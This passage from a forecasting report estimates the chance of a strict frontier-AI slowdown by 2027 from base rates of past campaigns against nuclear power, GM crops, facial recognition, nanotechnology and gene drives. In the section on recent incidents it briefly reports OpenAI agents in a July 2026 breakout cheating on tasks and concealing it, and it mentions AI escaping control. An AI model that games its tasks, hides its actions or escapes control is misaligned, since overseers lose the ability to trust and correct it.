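- **Amazon** extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to review images and video.
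- **Microsoft** kept its restriction and in 2024 applied it to facial recognition built on the OpenAI models it sells. Its promise never covered police outside the United States.

About two dozen American states and local governments restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. Some soon eased their restrictions as crime rose. Virginia ended its near-ban on local police use in 2022, and New Orleans loosened its ban the same year. San Francisco kept its ban, but its police officers sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

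Specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI sold most of the systems that police forces used, and none of them joined the pause. Clearview said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. The best software kept getting more accurate during the pause.

The pauses cost the three companies very little. One sheriff's office in Oregon, a showcase customer for Rekognition, paid Amazon about $7 a month. The companies also gave up a type of customer rather than a line of research, whereas an AI lab that slowed its frontier training would be holding back its research.

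### Nanotechnology and gene drives

Nanotechnology works with materials a few billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In 2002, ETC Group, which later campaigned against geoengineering, called for a moratorium on new synthetic nanoparticles until governments had safety rules. It had some help from publicity, including Prince Charles's expression of concern in 2003 and newspaper stories about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything.

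Governments funded the field instead. In December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering studied the risks in 2004 at the government's request. They recommended tighter regulation and advised against releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment until more was known, but rejected a moratorium.

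In March 2006 the campaign seemed to get its warning shot when about 100 people in Germany fell ill, some with fluid in their lungs, after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium, but German officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Campaigners eventually won some labelling rules, including an EU requirement for cosmetics that took effect in 2013, but these rules did not stop anyone from making the products.

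The gene drive campaign had a better opportunity because it could ask an existing treaty body to act. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Critics fear that nobody could recall a gene drive after its release.

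In December 2016 more than 160 organisations asked members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Mexico, for a moratorium on gene drives. The members agreed only to urge caution. At their 2018 meeting in Egypt, African governments that wanted to preserve the possible use of gene drives against malaria helped to block a moratorium. In the final text, the members asked countries to assess the risks of each release and, where appropriate, to seek the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Both sides welcomed the text, but under it laboratory research could continue and countries could still release gene drives after an assessment.

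Nobody has yet released a gene drive into the wild, probably because the technology isn't ready and its developers planned years of trials with simpler modified mosquitoes first, rather than because of the campaign. Campaigners did win a local victory in August 2025, almost nine years after the Mexico meeting, when Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, the best-known project. Days earlier, the project had released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive.

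### Coding the cases

None of the six campaigns is a strict success. Four are loose successes, in which the restraint covered only one country or market and work continued elsewhere. Nuclear power is the only case in which opponents won mainly by raising costs and causing delay, and in which the largest effects took decades. The SST's opponents cut off its public funding, GM campaigners closed a market, and the facial recognition campaign threatened companies' reputations. These three campaigns each won their first real restraint within about four years.

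Nuclear power is the hardest case to code. Germany's phase-out came far too late to count, so the result depends on the Calvert Cliffs ruling. That ruling came roughly a year after the first calls for a national moratorium and held up licensing in the country with the largest nuclear industry. But a stricter coder would record a failure, because the opponents in that case had asked for environmental reviews rather than an end to nuclear power, and reactor orders continued to rise for two more years.

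For the SST, the count starts in 1967 with the Citizens League, the first organised opposition. The Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg had been warning about sonic booms since the early 1960s, but mostly alone. Gene drives are not among the 19 cases, and including them would add one failure.

| Case | Valuable and fast-moving? | Advocacy first? | Leading actors bound | Work slowed? | Years to restraint | Owed to advocacy | Result |
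|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | At least one | Not within five years | About 1 (German phase-out: over 30) | High for the 1971 ruling | Loose success (borderline) |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | At least one | Only in the US | 4 (overland ban: 6) | Medium | Loose success |
| GM crops | Yes | Yes | At least one | Only in Europe | About 2 | High | Loose success |
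| Facial recognition | Yes | Yes | At least one | No | 1 for city bans, 2 for company pauses | High | Loose success |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | None | No | None after more than 20 | None to attribute | Failure |
| Gene drives (not among the 19) | Yes | Yes | None in time | No | None in time (Burkina Faso: almost 9) | None to attribute | Failure |

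## Calculating a base rate from the cases

Campaigners won some restraint within five years in 16 of the 19 cases. The restraint bound most of the leading actors and measurably slowed a valuable, fast-moving technology in only two cases. The table uses the types from the original list, so solar geoengineering appears among the civilian campaigns.

| Type | Cases | Strict successes | Loose successes only | Failures |
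|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research pause | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Treaty | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Civilian campaign | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 19 | 2 | 14 | 3 |

The strict successes are the recombinant DNA pause and the 1958 nuclear test moratorium. Both also meet the loose definition. The raw shares are 10.5% for strict success (two of 19 cases) and 84.2% for loose success (16 of 19).

The loose share is so high because it includes limited restraints, such as a court ruling that delayed American reactor licences and a British team's decision to cancel one balloon experiment. In 12 of the 16 cases, the restraint left most of the leading actors free to continue. The loose rate therefore means only that an organised campaign will probably stop somebody from doing something. OpenAI's partial pause in July 2026 arguably met that standard already, so the strict rate is more useful for forecasting.

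### Correcting for a small number of cases

With 19 cases, recoding one moves the share of strict successes by more than five percentage points. Counting bird flu as a strict success would raise the share to 15.8%, and no longer counting the test moratorium as one would lower it to 5.3%. If both strict successes had failed, the share would be zero, but 19 failures would not show that success is impossible.

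Two standard corrections avoid this by starting with an assumption about the true success rate, *p*, before looking at any cases. The older one, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that the cases are independent and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (Zabell 1989). After *s* successes in *n* cases, each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). The average of *p* under those weights is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

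The other correction uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1. It adds half a success and half a failure to the observed cases, so the estimate is (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* states this formula for coin flips.

| Successes in 19 cases | Raw share | (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
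| 0 | 0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0% to 12.2% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.6% to 22.1% |
| 2 (strict) | 10.5% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 2.2% to 29.7% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 4.7% to 36.4% |
| 16 (loose) | 84.2% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 63.6% to 95.3% |

The Jeffreys version suits strict success better, because the record contains only two real successes and a whole imaginary one would be a large addition. The calculations below use the Jeffreys figure of 12.5% unless otherwise noted.

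The intervals come from a table in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001). The usual textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give −3.3% to 24.3% for two successes in 19, but a probability can't be negative. The paper shows that this method is also erratic in cases where it looks safe. When the true rate is 50%, the method's 95% interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 cases but only 90.4% with 18. For samples of 40 or fewer, the paper recommends either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, which gives a similar 2.9% to 31.4% here.

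Even the better intervals account only for chance variation in a random sample of independent cases. These 19 cases are not a random sample, and several influenced one another, so the real uncertainty is wider.

### Converting five years into the time left

The 12.5% is a chance over five years, and the market question has much less time to run. Suppose that a campaign which has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in every year, *h*. Its chance of getting through five years without success is (1 − *h*)^5, which must equal 1 − *p*. Its chance of success within *t* years is therefore:

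1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/5)

The period from 6 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 is 1.07 years. If *p* is 10%, the chance of success in that time is about 2.2%. The Jeffreys estimate of 12.5% gives 2.8%, and Laplace's 14.3% gives 3.2%. The ends of the 95% interval give 0.5% and 7.3%.

A base rate can also be estimated without the historical cases, from the AI campaign's own record of about 3.7 years without a strict success since the open letter of March 2023. Laplace's rule can't do this directly, because its answer depends on what counts as one trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is two-thirds if a trial lasts ten years, but 11/21 if it lasts one year. The paper proposes a formula that does not depend on the length of a trial. After *S* successes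 in *T* years, the chance of no success in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1). For the AI campaign, with no successes in 3.7 years, the formula gives a 22% chance of success before the deadline.

That figure is far too high because the formula adds an imaginary success to a short record that contains none. Sevilla and Erdil themselves warn that it performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism of Laplace's original rule, which would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950 at 50%, and suggests taking the first year's chance from a reference class instead. If that chance is 1/*M*, the chance for the next year after *N* years without success is 1/(*N* + *M* + 2).

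A five-year chance of 12.5% is about 2.6% a year, so *M* is about 38. After 3.7 years without success, the formula gives 2.3% for the coming year and 2.4% for the time up to the deadline. The AI campaign's record is so short that it lowers the estimate for the time up to the deadline only slightly, from 2.8%.

### When successes came

A constant rate is a convenient assumption, and the dates of past successes offer a rough test of it.

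| Time from first organised call | Successes | Cases (strict successes in bold) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 3 | **Recombinant DNA**, bird flu, other gain-of-function work |
| About 1 to 2 years | 7 | Nuclear power, facial recognition, mirror bacteria, landmines, blinding lasers, GM crops, solar geoengineering |
| About 3 years | 1 | Biological weapons |
| About 4 to 5 years | 5 | CFCs, supersonic airliners, human cloning, genome editing, **nuclear tests** |

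If the rate had been constant, about ten of the 16 successes would have come in the first two years, three in the third and three in the last two. The actual numbers were ten, one and five. With so few cases, a constant rate fits reasonably well.

The stronger reason to doubt a constant rate is that crises can temporarily make drastic measures acceptable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, finds that transformative technologies can open brief windows for ambitious proposals, most of which still fail. The usual example is the plans after 1945 for international control of atomic energy. An extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics as conditions that helped those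 plans.

Several restraints on the list followed a shock. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research three months after laboratory accidents became public, and three technology companies restricted facial recognition within three weeks of George Floyd's murder. Some of the broadest restraints also followed shocks, but came too late to meet the five-year limit. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten months after the Cuban missile crisis and the Montreal Protocol about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Neither strict success came soon after a shock. No accident preceded the recombinant DNA pause, and the test moratorium came more than four years after the fallout from the Bikini test.

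Shocks matter more for updating an estimate than for setting it. Suppose, for illustration, that shocks arrive once every five years on average and that strict success can happen only after one. About 13% of shocks must then lead to success for the five-year chance to be 12.5%. Before a shock, the chance for the remaining 1.07 years is still 2.8%. Immediately after one, it rises to about 16%, if governments and companies can act before the deadline. A forecaster who thinks OpenAI's July 2026 breakout was such a shock should start above 2.8% but well below 16%, because five months of the window have passed.

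The dates also allow an estimate that does not assume a constant rate. The AI campaign is 3.7 years old and will be almost 4.8 years old at the deadline. Of the 19 past campaigns, 17 reached the age of 3.7 years without a strict success. The exceptions are recombinant DNA, which had already succeeded, and mirror bacteria, whose campaign is only two years old. One of the 17, the campaign against nuclear tests, succeeded before it was 4.8 years old. With the Jeffreys correction, one success in 17 gives an estimate of 8.3%, with an interval of 0.6% to 24.4%. This is three times the constant-rate figure, but the difference depends entirely on counting the test moratorium as a strict success, which is the most disputable coding in the three tables. Without it, the estimate falls to 2.8%, the same as the constant-rate figure.

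### Checks that change the answer

Eight of the 19 technologies, including landmines and human cloning, were not both valuable and fast-moving when the campaign began. They could never have been strict successes, so counting them makes the strict rate misleadingly low. Without them, two of the remaining 11 cases are strict successes, or 20.8% after correction. The loose rate falls to eight in 11, because campaigners found it easier to restrain technologies that few people were in a hurry to develop. Cloning is a typical example, since the few people who said they had tried it were outside the scientific mainstream, according to Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015).

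Another check is to stop counting a case as a success if the leading powers stayed outside the agreement, as the United States, Russia and China did with landmines. Such cases should stay in the total, because a campaign that doesn't bind the leading actors has failed at what the forecaster wants to measure. That leaves four cases in which the restraint bound most of the leading actors, regardless of how valuable the technology was: recombinant DNA, bird flu, nuclear tests and blinding lasers. The resulting base rate is 22.5%.

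Some cases are also linked, so 19 overstates how much evidence there is. A cautious forecaster could form five groups:

- the two kinds of pathogen research
- recombinant DNA and genome editing, since Paul Berg helped organise meetings on both
- nuclear tests and the nuclear freeze
- landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, which share campaigners and a UN forum
- nanotechnology and solar geoengineering, both targets of ETC Group

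Counting each group of linked cases as one case, and adding the eight unlinked cases, gives a total of 13. The success rate depends on which case represents each group. Both strict successes are the older case in a pair, so using the oldest case from each group gives two successes in 13, and using the newest gives none. Counting every case but dividing each group's weight equally among its members gives one in 13, or 7.7%.

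Forgotten failures probably matter most, and a list of agreements can hide them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) give a table of 44 entries, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and code only six as outright failures. Yet they also call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", because states usually compete over weapons without any agreement. Hardly any of that competition appears in their table, which is built around agreements.

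Successful restraint can also be forgotten, since a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, so a set of 19 is small by comparison. But adding them all would repeat the error of collecting only cases of restraint, and many had other causes, such as cost, and involved no campaign.

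The list is known to omit three cases: the failed campaign for a gene drive moratorium, the failed push for international control of nuclear energy, and the Kazakh protests against nuclear tests, which were probably a loose success. Adding these and a guess of eight forgotten failures brings the total to 30 cases and the strict rate to 8.1%. The rate would fall to 2.5% if there were about 80 forgotten failures and no forgotten successes.

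The harshest test applies the market question's three conditions to the past cases, and neither of the two strict successes clearly met two of them. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work resemble labs that slow down voluntarily, but no treaty or set of national laws stopped the experiments. The three nuclear powers halted their tests through separate promises, without signing an agreement. By this test, none of the 19 cases counts as a success.

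| Definition or check | Successes | Five-year rate | 95% interval | Chance by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, all cases | 2 of 19 | 12.5% | 2.2% to 29.7% | 2.8% |
| Strict, valuable and fast-moving technologies only | 2 of 11 | 20.8% | 4.0% to 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Strict, linked cases sharing a vote | 1 of 13 | 10.7% | 0.8% to 30.7% | 2.4% |
| Strict, with 11 added cases | 2 of 30 | 8.1% | 1.4% to 19.7% | 1.8% |
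| Strict, valuable and fast-moving only, with 11 added cases | 2 of 22 | 10.9% | 1.9% to 26.1% | 2.4% |
| Strict, without the test moratorium | 1 of 19 | 7.5% | 0.6% to 22.1% | 1.7% |
| Strict, without the test moratorium, with 11 added cases | 1 of 30 | 4.8% | 0.4% to 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Most leading actors bound, any technology | 4 of 19 | 22.5% | 7.6% to 42.6% | 5.3% |
| Market question's two-of-three rule | 0 of 19 | 2.5% | 0% to 12.2% | 0.5% |
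| Loose, all cases | 16 of 19 | 82.5% | 63.6% to 95.3% | 31% |

The five-year rates use the Jeffreys correction, and the last column assumes a constant hazard rate. The row for 22 cases is probably the fairest, because it excludes cases that could not have counted and allows for forgotten ones. Its result is close to that of the simple calculation because these two adjustments nearly cancel out.

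A forecaster can defend a base rate of about 1% to 8% for strict success by the deadline, with a central estimate of 2% to 3%, before adjusting for how AI differs from these technologies. The low end excludes the test moratorium and adds failed campaigns that have been forgotten. The high end relies on the moratorium's timing. A rate as low as 0.5% would require judging past campaigns by a two-of-three rule that none of them was trying to satisfy.

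## What separated success from failure, and how frontier AI compares

Using the base rate of 2% to 3% for frontier AI assumes that it is an average case. A forecaster should raise the rate if AI resembles the technologies that campaigners restrained, and lower it if it resembles the ones they didn't. Seven conditions might make restraint easier: few producers, a visible disaster, a cheap substitute, low military value, compliance that outsiders can check, support from the leading actors, and a narrow definition of what is banned.

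Only three of the 19 campaigns failed outright, so success, loosely defined, is a poor test of which conditions matter. The four restraints that bound most of the leading actors within five years are more useful, so the table compares them with the three failures and with frontier AI.

| Case | Result | Few producers | Visible disaster | Cheap substitute | Low military value | Outsiders can check | Leading actors' support | Narrow ban |
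|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Most bound | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bird flu | Most bound | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests (1958) | Most bound | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Most bound | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze | Failure | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
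| Autonomous weapons | Failure | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nanotechnology | Failure | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Open | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

### Testing the seven conditions

Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to be easier when fewer countries have to agree. In 14 of the 19 cases, a few laboratories, companies or governments did most of the work on the technology. The exceptions are genome editing, landmines, autonomous weapons, nanotechnology and facial recognition. All four broad restraints are among those 14 cases, but that would happen by chance about 26% of the time if the number of producers made no difference. The nuclear freeze failed even though only two governments had to agree.

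A visible disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Of the four broad restraints, only the nuclear test moratorium followed a visible disaster, the fallout from Bikini. China kept building reactors after three serious nuclear accidents elsewhere. Disasters seem to affect when a restraint happens more than whether it does.

Cheap substitutes helped several campaigns. Aerosol makers switched propellants, airlines kept flying ordinary jets, and armies kept lasers that dazzle temporarily. None of the three failures had a close substitute, but neither did three of the four broad restraints. Those three lasted between seven months and three years. The fourth, the laser ban, had a substitute and is still in force. Substitutes may therefore matter more for keeping a restraint than for winning one.

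According to Scharre and Lamberth, military value is the most important influence on whether states want arms control. The weapons campaigns mostly fit this pattern. Generals had little use for biological weapons, landmines or blinding lasers, but much more for new nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Chemical weapons, which are not among the 19 cases, are a partial exception. They give a real advantage by forcing an enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have refrained from using them, partly for fear of retaliation. Among the 19, the exception is the pause in nuclear testing, which lasted less than three years.

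Checking compliance matters most when a secret violation could give the violator a decisive advantage. States can do without inspectors if they can observe each other in some other way, or if being cheated would do them little harm. An army that gave up blinding lasers, for example, would not lose a war because its enemy secretly kept some. Nuclear tests and biological weapons were harder to give up on trust, as the dispute over test inspections and the secret Soviet germ programme showed.

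The leading actors gave the strongest support to the research pauses, where the scientists doing the work signed the appeals. Campaigners also won partial restraints that the companies involved opposed, such as those on GM crops and supersonic airliners. The Pentagon opposed the laser ban until a month before governments adopted it. Companies' support can depend on what they expect to earn, as DuPont's did.

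A narrow ban is the only condition that fits all seven past cases in the table. The successful campaigns targeted particular experiments, test explosions or one type of laser. The failed campaigns were broader: the freeze would have covered all nuclear weapons, and the nanotechnology moratorium every new synthetic nanoparticle. But a narrow ban is not enough by itself, because many other narrow campaigns, such as the one against heritable genome editing, bound only some of the leading actors. Narrow bans are easier to win because they leave most of the valuable work alone. This is a serious problem for AI campaigners, since a ban narrow enough to win might not slow frontier AI enough to count as a slowdown.

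Nineteen cases can't settle which of these conditions matter. Seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 possible combinations, and 19 cases can cover at most 15% of them. If each condition were assigned at random to four of the seven past cases in the table, there would be an 18% chance that at least one condition matched the results perfectly. The real chance of a false pattern is higher, because knowing the outcomes can bias how the cases are coded. The conditions can justify adjusting a base rate by a factor of two, but not by a factor of ten.

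### What favours restraint on AI

Frontier AI has supply bottlenecks that landmines and nanoparticles did not. A handful of companies lead the field, and they depend on an even more concentrated supply chain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) names two of its bottlenecks, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. A government that controlled the flow of advanced chips could therefore limit many developers at once.

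This advantage is shrinking. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that developing frontier capabilities is expensive, but copying existing ones costs less, and that cost is falling. Open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, and nobody can recall them after release. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that spreading hardware, better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could each leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

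The incidents of 2026 have given campaigners a partial warning shot. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin notes that the OpenAI agents in the July breakout were trying to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic also reported that users had tried to get its Claude models to help with research relevant to biological weapons. These events resemble the American laboratory accidents of 2014, which led to a pause in funding but not to a worldwide halt.

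The most unusual feature of the AI case is support from the companies. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement of the best models, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, Martin writes. In none of the campaigns against commercial products did most of the leading companies ask for limits within five years, and DuPont took 12.

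Their support has gaps. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement within days. Leicht and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), points out that if a single major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk could remain as before. The industry also has no agreed definition of pacing, so AI lacks the narrow target that the broad restraints had. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that "no AI" would be as vague a rule for militaries as "no industrialization" would have been in the late 19th century.

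### What counts against it

No earlier campaign threatened so much money. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, or roughly $800 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. By comparison, Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program by cutting $134 million in funding, and CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's revenue. AI users also have no close substitute, although they could keep using existing models during a slowdown.

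The rivalry between the United States and China adds a second motive to the commercial one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that either motive would be enough to keep development going. Companies would still compete for customers under a military agreement, and armed forces would still compete for better weapons if only companies agreed to stop. Politicians in both countries have used the rivalry to reject a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts in the same article, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, described the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering".

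AI companies that call for restraint are in an awkward position when they also do military work. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. If so, the company leading the calls for restraint was also helping the American government use AI against its rivals, which gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that the company would slow down in good faith.

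### Could outsiders check an AI slowdown?

Training a frontier model takes large data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so most verification proposals start with them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition that limited dangerous research and the scale of training.

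*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a well-funded government will try to cheat. It concludes that a combination of imperfect verification methods could still work, and gives timescales as short as one to two years. Even one year would use up nearly all the time before the market question closes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a faster approach, in which both governments give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This needs no new technology, but each government would have to let outsiders into companies that hold its military secrets.

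The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a theory of why that is so hard, summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not built into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Otherwise inspectors have to see so much that their visits become a security risk. AI meets neither condition. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that countries could still control the development of superintelligence.

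Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips because researchers can improve them without building anything visible. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. To catch up with a paused leader, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's computing power would need to become ten times more efficient, which takes about 3.3 halvings. That would take a little over two years, or about four and a half with 1% of the leader's computing power. The estimate's 95% interval runs from five to 14 months per halving, so the 10% case could take from 17 to 47 months. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, but automation could speed it up.

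Gan models a related problem, in which an agreement weakens as both sides keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, fewer new ideas reach the follower as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. After two years of growth in computing power, a secret restart would close the same gap in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to respond. In the main example, both countries do better by cooperating until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

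Those dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. They also matter less for the market question than for a long pause. A slowdown that began in 2027 would be at most a year old at the deadline, which is too soon for hidden chips or better algorithms to have undermined it. Weak verification mainly makes a slowdown less likely to begin. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

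### Can anyone hold AI back?

Suleyman argues in *The Coming Wave* that useful technologies become cheaper and spread because governments, companies and researchers each have their own reasons to keep developing them. Stopping one group does not stop the others. AI fits this argument better than most technologies, since a trained model is a file that people can copy.

The argument is convincing about the long run, but a temporary slowdown would be enough for a yes. It is also stronger for spreading existing models than for creating better ones, which still takes enormous data centres. Suleyman does not conclude that companies should race. As the head of Microsoft's superintelligence team, he told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to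 Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated cases of technological restraint for AI Impacts, thinks people overestimate how drastic a lasting restraint would have to be. After 1978, American companies started almost no new reactors for decades because ordinary regulation made them uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that this construction would nearly stop might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger adds that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and investors, which seldom move abroad when regulation destroys them, so preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread.

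This is a good answer to those who say that only a world government could restrain AI, but it is much weaker as a forecast for 2027. The nuclear slowdown took many years and owed much to weak demand and cheaper competitors. China already has a large cluster of AI developers, so development could continue there even if American rules drove no one abroad. Heninger also suggested that policymakers could not easily tell AI's economic promise from the hype around other technologies, but that is much harder to believe in 2026, with trillion-dollar companies at stake.

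Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the race may be easier to stop than people assume. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, racing too lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing regardless of what the other does. In a stag hunt, enough trust between the two sides is sufficient for both to slow down, but assuming that the other side will race can make the race happen.

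The example works only if both governments believe the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't will race whatever its rival does, and public statements from Washington and Beijing suggest that neither is convinced yet. Leicht and Singer think China may reconsider if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Even if the governments trusted each other, someone would have to decide when development could resume, and Carlsmith worries that international evaluators would leak each country's algorithms to its rivals. An authority strong enough to enforce the rules could also concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

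Martin is more pessimistic and calls the companies' situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Even leaders who want to slow down face investors who would punish them for it, and AI shares fell after the September appeals. Many people in the industry also believe that somebody will eventually build anything that is possible. But in Martin's account, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage, which sounds more like a stag hunt. Investors don't always prevail either, since Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Martin's pessimism is more persuasive about a 2027 deadline, because no institution yet exists to give the companies that assurance.

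Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) sees more chance that governments will act. It warns against relying on Trump and Xi but also against ruling them out, since fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. That is a reason to keep the estimate above zero but not to raise it much, because leaders can discuss a danger for years without limiting anything. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

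### How far to move the base rate

The factors below are judgements, kept close to 1 because the evidence is thin. A factor of 2 doubles the base rate and a factor of 0.5 halves it.

| Feature of frontier AI | Factor | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Few leading developers and a concentrated chip supply | 1.2 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Recent incidents | 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Company leaders asking for limits | 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
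| Sums invested and no close substitute | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| US-China rivalry and military use | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Software that is hard to inspect, efficiency gains and open-weight models | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 |
| No agreed, narrow target | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 |

The adjustment for few developers is small because 14 of the 19 past cases had the same advantage, so the base rate already includes most of its effect. The adjustment for inspection is also small because a slowdown only has to last months to count.

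The seven factors multiply to about 0.5, which lowers a base rate of 2.5% to about 1.3%. Some of them overlap, because the incidents helped prompt the leaders' appeals and rivalry is a large part of why verification is difficult. Keeping only the stronger factor from each of those two pairs gives a product of about 0.4 and a chance of 1%.

The incidents and the leaders' appeals are recent news, so a forecaster who updates separately on the events of 2026 would count them twice by including them here. The other five factors alone lower 2.5% to about 0.4%.

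## What AI safety advocacy has done since 2023

When company leaders began asking for slower progress in 2026, campaigners had already been asking for this for more than three years. More advocacy might produce a slowdown by the end of 2027 if advocacy changed the leaders' minds, but if incidents changed them, the forecast depends mainly on whether more occur.

### Open letters and a book

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training for at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the text, the signers wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.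 More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

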